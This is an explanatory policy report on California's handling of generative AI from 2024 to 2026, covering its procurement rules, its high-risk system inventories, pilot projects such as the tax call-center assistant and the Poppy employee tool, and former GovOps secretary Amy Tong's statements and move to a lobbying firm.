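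The California Department of Technology's next inventory, the *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), undermined the first. In June 2026 it listed six systems in use, one in development and one that the state had abandoned after a trial. The prison department had three: one that helps assign people to rehabilitation programs, one that predicts arrests after release, and one that recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end parole. California State University used two, to monitor exams and detect AI-written assignments. The sixth was EDD's fraud detector, supplied by Thomson Reuters, whose software had figured in the 2024 criticism. KPBS ran a CalMatters story whose headline emphasized that the state had failed to report some of the systems a year earlier.

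The entries also show how much the role of a "human in the loop" can vary. Prison staff can override the tool that assigns rehabilitation programs, but they cannot change an automated score from the tool that predicts arrests. The highest score bars a person from the state's community reentry programs, and anyone who disputes a score must appeal to the county that reported the criminal record.

Six other agencies, including the departments of finance and transportation, reported high-risk systems and then withdrew those reports. CDT gives advice, but each agency decides for itself whether a system meets the definition. The second inventory is therefore evidence that such systems exist, but there may be more than the six it lists. LAist reported that the law also excludes the courts and the University of California. Courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties have begun testing an AI tool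 that drafts orders and writes research memos.

None of the six systems in use seems to meet the state's definition of GenAI. The one clear example was the abandoned trial, in which the university used a customized GPT to check whether job applicants met minimum qualifications. So the purchasing rules that Tong defended probably apply to few, if any, of the systems that the state considers most consequential.

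### Vulnerable communities, new contract terms and vendors' complaints

In March 2024 the state required departments to assess a tool's effects and promised to provide a method later for judging its effects on vulnerable communities. Until the December 2024 guidelines provided that method, departments had only broad questions to work with, such as whether a tool was culturally appropriate and whether they had framed a problem unfairly.

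Some of the same concerns appear in the rewritten risk form. A department must explain whether a tool affects a particular community or anyone under 18, and CDT's suggested safeguards include testing with different demographic groups and supporting several languages. But these questions are in the second part of the form, so a department that rates a translation tool as low-risk doesn't have to answer them. A tool that feeds a public website should be rated at least moderate, because CDT puts public-facing systems in that group. However, CDT's low-risk examples include translation, so the CIO has to notice that the tool's public use matters more.

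New policies and contract terms took effect on February 20, 2025. The California Department of Technology (CDT)'s *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025) required departments to run early trials of GenAI in CDT's sandbox, report security incidents promptly and, by January 2026, publish documentation about the data used to train their systems. Vendors now have to disclose GenAI only if it is part of what they deliver or has a "material impact" on risk, functionality or contract performance. This rule applies to technology and telecommunications purchases, whereas the 2024 rule covered all purchases. The letter also retired the fact sheet.

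Under the narrower rule, vendors do not have to report every trivial feature. The rule also leaves more to the judgment of vendors, who are usually the first to know whether their products contain GenAI and have a commercial reason to consider the impact immaterial.

Some vendors still complained about the extra work. Tong, who had just left GovOps to become a senior counselor to Newsom, defended the rules that month in Industry Insider's *Tong on New Senior Counselor Role*. She argued that openness at the start would reduce back-and-forth and "save a lot of scrutiny down the road." She also called privacy a very hot topic in the Legislature, "and rightfully so." She was careful not to speak for CDT, and said the state would adjust the process if it became too laborious.

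Her argument is plausible. A department that learns about GenAI after choosing a vendor may have to reopen the privacy review, which takes everyone more work than a question in the solicitation. But she offered no figures, and in the same interview she promised to shorten a purchasing process that she agreed was still lengthy. She defended disclosure mainly as a way to save time and protect privacy. Those reasons are the most likely to persuade vendors, but they would not justify keeping a check that was slow but caught dangerous tools.

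### The March 2026 order

Newsom addressed AI purchasing again on March 30, 2026, after Tong had left state government. His *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave the Department of General Services and CDT 120 days, or until July 28, to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. Companies would attest to and explain their safeguards against harmful bias, violations of civil rights and liberties, and illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. GovOps had the same deadline to recommend ways to keep the state from contracting with companies that a court had found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

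Under the 2024 rules, a department asks what a chatbot will do in its own call center. A certification would also cover what the vendor does to stop other people from misusing its technology, which the state's form barely covers. The three harms listed in the order do not include weapons or loss of control over AI systems, although the list is not exhaustive.

If the federal government designates a company as a supply chain risk, the order requires the state's chief information security officer to review the decision. If the officer finds it improper, the two departments will issue guidance so that state agencies can keep buying from that company.

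In *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, Newsom's office presented the order as a way to ensure that vendors meet strong standards. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026), called the order "legally modest" because it directs departments to make recommendations that the state *may* adopt. The law firm's description is more accurate. A certification would also be only as reliable as the state's ability to check it, and the order provides for companies to explain their own policies but doesn't provide for anyone to test them.

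Few results were public by early December 2026. The order called for a toolkit to help departments collect and keep less personal data. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *Data minimization and privacy toolkit* fits that description, and it gives advice on removing unneeded data and writing privacy into vendor contracts. It is undated and does not mention the order, so the office may have started it before the order. The state does not appear to have published any vendor certifications. The departments may still have met their deadline, since their recommendations were due to the governor, not the public.

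The recitals of the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, list what Newsom's 2023 order produced, including the purchasing guidelines and the guidelines on vulnerable communities. For the March order, they list only its aims. They also mention a law Newsom signed in September to certify independent organizations that review AI models for safety risks. These organizations' reviews could provide the outside check that vendor attestations lack, if the state required them in its contracts.

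## Pilots, the university summit and Tong's later statements, 2024 to 2026

The state found the GenAI tools for its first pilots through a "request for innovative ideas", a method Newsom introduced by executive order in January 2019 as a "flexible approach to procurement", according to Industry Insider — California. A department publishes a problem statement, such as long waits on a tax helpline, instead of specifying a product, and companies propose ways to solve it.

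### How the 2024 pilots worked

The Department of General Services issued five problem statements in January 2024 and awarded ten contracts that spring, according to the California Government Operations Agency's *2024 GovOps Accomplishments Report* (2025). The state paid $1 for each pilot and gave each company six months in a sandbox that CDT built and maintained. The companies ran their own applications there using only public, non-sensitive data, which the state continued to control. State employees worked alongside the companies, and CDT helped assess each tool's accuracy, security and privacy.

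The California Government Operations Agency's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024) names five companies. The agency's later list of contracts adds a sixth, the translation company Smartling.

| Problem | Department | Companies | Contract announced in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic congestion | Transportation (Caltrans) | Accenture, Deloitte | Accenture |
| Safety of cyclists, pedestrians and other vulnerable road users | Caltrans | Deloitte, INRIX | Deloitte |
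| Answering business tax questions | Tax and Fee Administration | Ignyte Group, SymSoft | SymSoft |
| Information on benefits for people with limited English | Health and Human Services | Accenture, Smartling | None |
| Writing up inspections of health care facilities | Public Health | Accenture, Ignyte Group | None |

Tong said the state would learn by testing, with "a human in the loop at every step". She also told the Associated Press it was "a very good sign" that so many companies were working on GenAI for government services (Fortune, 2024).

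Sandbox testing was a cheap and fairly safe way to compare tools. A wrong answer could not hurt a taxpayer, and for most of the problems a department could compare two companies. But because the tests used public data, the state could learn whether a tool found the right tax rule but not how it handled a caller's personal details. The $1 fee also left companies to pay for most of the work themselves, which is easier for a large consulting firm than for a small one.

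### What the state measured

The 2023 order told the state to measure residents' access to services and support for state employees, but the state has published very little on either. Its list of GenAI reports includes none on the pilots' results. Most of the available numbers concern the tax department's call center, and journalists obtained several of them.

The department's pilot contract with Ignyte (2024) set sensible goals of shorter calls, shorter waits and fewer abandoned calls, particularly at peak filing times. In April 2025, the California Governor's Office announced in *Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies to improve efficiency in state government* (2025) that SymSoft's tool, which used Anthropic's model Claude, had cut the time needed for an average inquiry. The announcement gave no figure, and neither did the California Department of Tax and Fee Administration's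 *California Moving Forward with Generative Artificial Intelligence in State Call Center* (2025), published a week later.

Neither announcement gave the pilot's accuracy results. Hollingsworth (2025), in *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI*, described a December 2024 report that the trade publication Tax Notes had obtained. The accuracy of SymSoft's tool fell by 6 percent in the first phase and rose by 4 percent in the second. The article does not give the starting accuracy or the baseline for the 4 percent rise. If the rise was measured from the end of the first phase, the tool finished about 2 percent less accurate than it began.

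The employees who tested the tools worried that newer colleagues would not recognize a wrong or incomplete answer. This is a serious problem for relying on a "human in the loop", because the least experienced agents need the most help and are the least able to check it. Almost all the testers wanted the technology to be at least as accurate as a person.

The department launched the tool on August 22, 2025, under a $444,600 contract. Government Technology's *In California, an AI Assistant Is Helping Collect Taxes*, a reprint from The Sacramento Bee, explains how it works. Software transcribes the call and removes personal information. The tool then identifies the caller's question, searches the department's reference material and drafts an answer, which the agent reviews before passing it on. An initial analysis found that this saved 1.5% of agents' time on calls, which the department estimated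 would let it answer over 10,000 more calls a year.

Call center chief Thor Dunn called even that 1.5% time saving a major improvement, but it looks small compared with the problem the department wanted to solve. Across the center's roughly 120 agents, it equals the work of fewer than two people. The center normally receives 42,000 calls a month. In peak months the number rises by over half, and the department borrows 280 employees from other work. A 1.5% saving would let agents handle roughly 950 more calls in such a month, against an increase of at least 21,000. However, the figure dates from when only about a quarter of agents had started using the tool, and the department also hoped for better answers.

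Taxpayers bear much of the risk if the answers are worse. The department excuses people from tax and penalties if they relied on its incorrect written advice, but not if they relied on what an agent told them by phone. It told Hollingsworth that taxpayers would not receive the tool's answers in writing, although in May it had planned to use the tool for live chat and email too. Pete Sepp of the National Taxpayers Union said taxpayers were left with the same options as before. Victoria Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the tool an "extremely high-risk use case", but under the state's risk form, general tax information is a moderate-risk use.

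Even less is known about the other pilots. The two Caltrans contracts account for nearly $3.5 million of the three contracts' $3.9 million cost. Newsom's office credited Deloitte's tool with identifying high-collision locations and recommending improvements, but did not say whether Caltrans already knew about those locations. The pilot for people with limited English was the most direct test of residents' access to services, but the state does not appear to have published its results or explained why it led to no contract in April.

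In KQED's *A Kinder, Gentler DOGE?*, Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, suggested that agencies ask, among other things, whether they had evidence that a tool worked as intended and whether it was the most cost-effective answer. The pilots were a good opportunity to answer both questions in public. Instead, the state moved on to a second round of pilots, again for $1 each, on housing, budget analysis and jobs.

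### Poppy and the agreements with AI companies

The state's largest internal GenAI project is Poppy, an assistant that the California Department of Technology (CDT) built for state employees. They can use it to draft letters, summarize documents and research policy, with access to several companies' models through one state-run system. Under the terms in CDT's *Poppy Pilot*, the pilot began on September 29, 2025, and was free for state bodies, with up to 100 users each. More than 70 departments and 2,700 employees took part, according to CDT's *Poppy* (2026), the announcement of the assistant's statewide release on July 1, 2026. Users reported saving time on high-volume tasks, but the state again gave no figures.

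The California Department of Technology (CDT) used the state's own procedure to rate Poppy as moderate-risk, according to its budget request, *Poppy* (2026). That rating depends on keeping confidential information out, since any such data would make a tool high-risk. Poppy automatically detects personal information, and CDT says its controls help prevent employees from entering personal, health and federal tax data. Yet CDT also promotes Poppy in the request as a way to safeguard "sensitive and confidential state data". If employees are supposed to use it for confidential work, the moderate rating is hard to justify.

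A shared system gives a small department with no AI specialists the same security as a large one, and its employees have less reason to paste state data into a free chatbot. But CDT also tells departments that they don't need to manage their own security reviews. Under the 2024 rules, the assessment of a tool depended on how a particular department would use it, and a single review of Poppy can't cover every use in more than 70 departments.

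Poppy's finances are uncertain too. *Rate Adjustments* (2026), from the California Department of Technology (CDT), set a price of $8 per user per month, or between $7,500 and $50,000 a month for a department that wants a shared allowance. CDT expected to lose about $1.1 million in the first year and make a small surplus in the second, on revenue of nearly $4 million. At $8 a month, that revenue would require about 41,000 users, 15 times as many as in the pilot. CDT wrote that Poppy needed no budget request, although CDT had already asked for $1 million. Since September 2, departments have been able to get their own separate version and choose its models and features.

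Poppy now competes with commercial products that the state arranged for agencies to get at a discount. CDT had warned in the budget request that without more money for Poppy, departments would turn to off-the-shelf products without adequate oversight. About six weeks after the Legislature received that request, Newsom announced a deal that gives state and local agencies Claude at half price, according to *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools to State, Local* (Maxwell, 2026). StateScoop reports that the state will judge each deployment under its AI policies. On December 4, 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* announced a similar agreement for ChatGPT, with half-price usage and no monthly platform fee per user.

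Residents may soon deal with GenAI more directly. In September the California Governor's Office (2026) presented AskCA, a prototype that guides people through events such as finding a job, starting a business or recovering from a disaster. When an assistant answers residents directly, no employee can catch a mistake before it reaches the public, as one can with Poppy or the tax assistant.

The state's 2026 inventory of high-risk systems omitted Poppy and several of the GenAI pilots, as HSJ Chronicle's *California Acknowledges Using High-Risk AI Tools* pointed out. The omissions may be correct under the law, which covers only systems that make or assist significant decisions about people. But residents cannot learn from the inventory about the GenAI tools that state employees are most likely to use.

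### The universities and the 2024 summit

The summit that Newsom had ordered with UC Berkeley and Stanford took place in May 2024, but few details are on record. The Governor's Office gave it one sentence in the April 2025 announcement, which describes Newsom as a co-host and the participants as leaders from universities, industry, civil society and government. The announcement names none of the other participants and reports no decisions or recommendations. Tong may well have taken part, since her agency was leading the state's GenAI work at the time, but the announcement does not mention her.

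The partnership has a clearer outcome. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts* (2025) announced formal partnerships with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, UC Berkeley and four other organizations that December, more than two years after the order. The partners are to help the state design, deploy and evaluate digital services. The first pilots most obviously lacked independent evaluation. Newsom also set up an advisory council on technology, whose members include Daniel Ho, the Stanford law professor who testified in Sacramento in 2024.

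### Preparing state workers

The state published reports on its workforce in July 2024 and July 2025. For the first, the Office of Data and Innovation spent two months studying GenAI jobs in private industry and listed the skills that entry-level, mid-career and senior employees would need. In July 2024 the state also began offering courses, including a free one on the responsible use of AI, and it had more than 20 by the end of 2025. The second report, the State of California's *Supporting a GenAI-ready State Workforce* (2025), supplied the criteria that the order required for judging GenAI's effects on employees. Managers are to ask how a tool has affected planning, talent management, performance culture and evaluation. These headings, taken from a general federal framework for managing staff, are reasonable for a discussion but too broad to settle whether a tool has made someone's job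 worse. The most specific lesson from the pilots was that each GenAI project needs a permanent team, with one person in charge of research on its users.

Workers' representatives wanted a larger part in the projects. Anica Walls, president of SEIU Local 1000, which represents the tax department's employees, told The Sacramento Bee that the state often consulted the union too late. A GovOps spokesperson replied that labor partners had met with state teams more than a dozen times. Both could be right, because a union can attend many meetings after managers have chosen the problem and the tool.

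### Tong before the Little Hoover Commission

In May 2024, the month the pilots began, Tong testified before the Little Hoover Commission, an independent body that reviews state government operations. Government Technology's *California Working on ‘Responsible Adoption’ of Generative AI* reports that she described the state as "trying to not follow the rush" to use the latest technology "because it's a fun thing to do". She said AI should supplement some 250,000 state workers, not replace them, and gave call centers as an example. She also said the federal government's purchasing agency was already drawing on California's guidelines.

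The commissioners mostly praised the state's work, but some worried about failed projects and about risks to critical infrastructure. Tong acknowledged the risks and said the state was monitoring the pilots carefully and keeping them in sandboxes.

Tong's answer addresses part of the first worry. A sandbox can expose a bad tool before anyone relies on it, and several first-round pilots ended without a contract. But it can't show whether a tool will still work when hundreds of employees use it on real cases. It also has little to do with threats to infrastructure, which Cal OES handled, so Tong was answering there for work mostly outside her agency.

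Her promise about jobs was more consistent. At a showcase for AI companies that September, she said the goal was to "enhance our services, not replace our workforce". The tax department's project fits that description so far, since its stated aim is to stop borrowing employees from other work. But saving time lets a future administration hire fewer people, and Tong could not bind that administration to her promise.

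The commission published its report in December 2024. Industry Insider — California's *Little Hoover to Circle Back on AI in Government Report* lists the report's nine recommendations. The commission favored giving employees general-purpose GenAI tools and removing barriers to adoption, but also better risk assessment, more say for workers, an AI council and a dedicated legislative committee. It called for a state AI computing center and, according to Government Technology's *California Employees Should All Get AI Training*, mandatory training.

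Poppy largely meets the request for general-purpose tools. The commission's most important recommendation for public safety was to extend the GenAI purchasing and risk rules to all technologies with significant risk. Two months before the hearing, Tong had defended those rules against the complaint that they would not have covered the software involved in wrongly denied unemployment claims. The recommended change would cover such software. The commission scheduled a hearing for August 27, 2026, to review what the state had done.

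### From state government to Ballard Partners

Tong left GovOps in February 2025 to become a senior counselor to Newsom, working on government efficiency, technology and recovery from the Los Angeles wildfires. She no longer ran a large organization. In her interview with Industry Insider that month, she distanced this work from the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, and said the state aimed to maintain services on a tight budget instead of cutting them. She wanted more open demonstrations by vendors, outside the formal purchasing process.

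That April she spoke to California's county governments about using GenAI to support their workers. CSAC's *Back to the Future* (2025), a summary from the counties' association, reports that she recommended hands-on training and listening to employees' ideas. She described the state's pilots as narrow uses and invited local governments to contact CDT about its sandbox. She also suggested that GenAI might help people rebuilding after the fires get through the permit process. The summary records no warning from her about AI beyond its effects on the workforce.

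Tong left state government on January 31, 2026, after 31 years, according to StateScoop's *Amy Tong, California's longtime public servant, leaves state government*. On June 1 she became a partner at the lobbying firm Ballard Partners, to lead its new practice on AI and emerging technology from Sacramento. Ballard Partners (2026) quoted her as wanting to "drive meaningful results for our clients". The firm has significant ties to the White House, according to Industry Insider — California's *Former State CIO Tong to Join Ballard Partners, Run AI Practice*. Tong kept her seat on California's Racial Equity Commission, to which she was appointed in February.

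The firm did not name the practice's clients. StateScoop describes them as government clients, while the firm refers more broadly to organizations that want advice on AI regulation and purchasing. Tong is now a partner in a lobbying firm and has a financial interest in its clients' success. Her statements since June are therefore weaker evidence of her own views than her statements as a state official, although officials also have to satisfy an employer.

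### "Curb the development of AI"

Tong discussed AI risk in an interview about her new job in StateScoop's *Former California technology leader Amy Tong to lead new AI working group*. She said that because AI was evolving so rapidly, "we really need to find a way to curb the development of ...". She added that this should not stifle innovation and called for "a very balanced approach".

Taken literally, this goes further than anything she had said as secretary, when she talked about how the state should use AI and not about whether companies should build it more slowly. But she then said that people could focus on the "actual application of AI" rather than talk so much about developing the tool, and it would be hard to curb development while paying less attention to it. She may have meant only that someone should guide AI toward useful purposes, which would be close to the "middle ground"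 she described in 2023. She proposed no measure, such as a limit on training or a required safety test, that would clarify what she meant.

She was clearer about who should regulate. California, she said, "does what needs to be done" when there are no federal rules, but she hoped to help persuade federal officials to adopt nationwide regulation so that AI companies would not face different rules in each state. There is a good case for this, since models cross state lines and a weak law in one state can undermine a strong law in another. But a national law could also be weaker than California's and override it. Tong did not say whether states should keep the power to go further, and the effect of her proposal on safety depends mainly on that. Companies that sell AI nationwide would benefit from a single set of rules whether or not the rules were strict.

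Three and a half months later, on September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI, Kuang reported. Two measures in the GovOps report that followed in November, the emergency shutdown powers and the cap on AI that designs its own successors, would curb development in the ordinary sense of the word. They are also state proposals, but Tong could consistently support them as a stopgap until Congress acts. She does not appear to have commented publicly on the order or the report.
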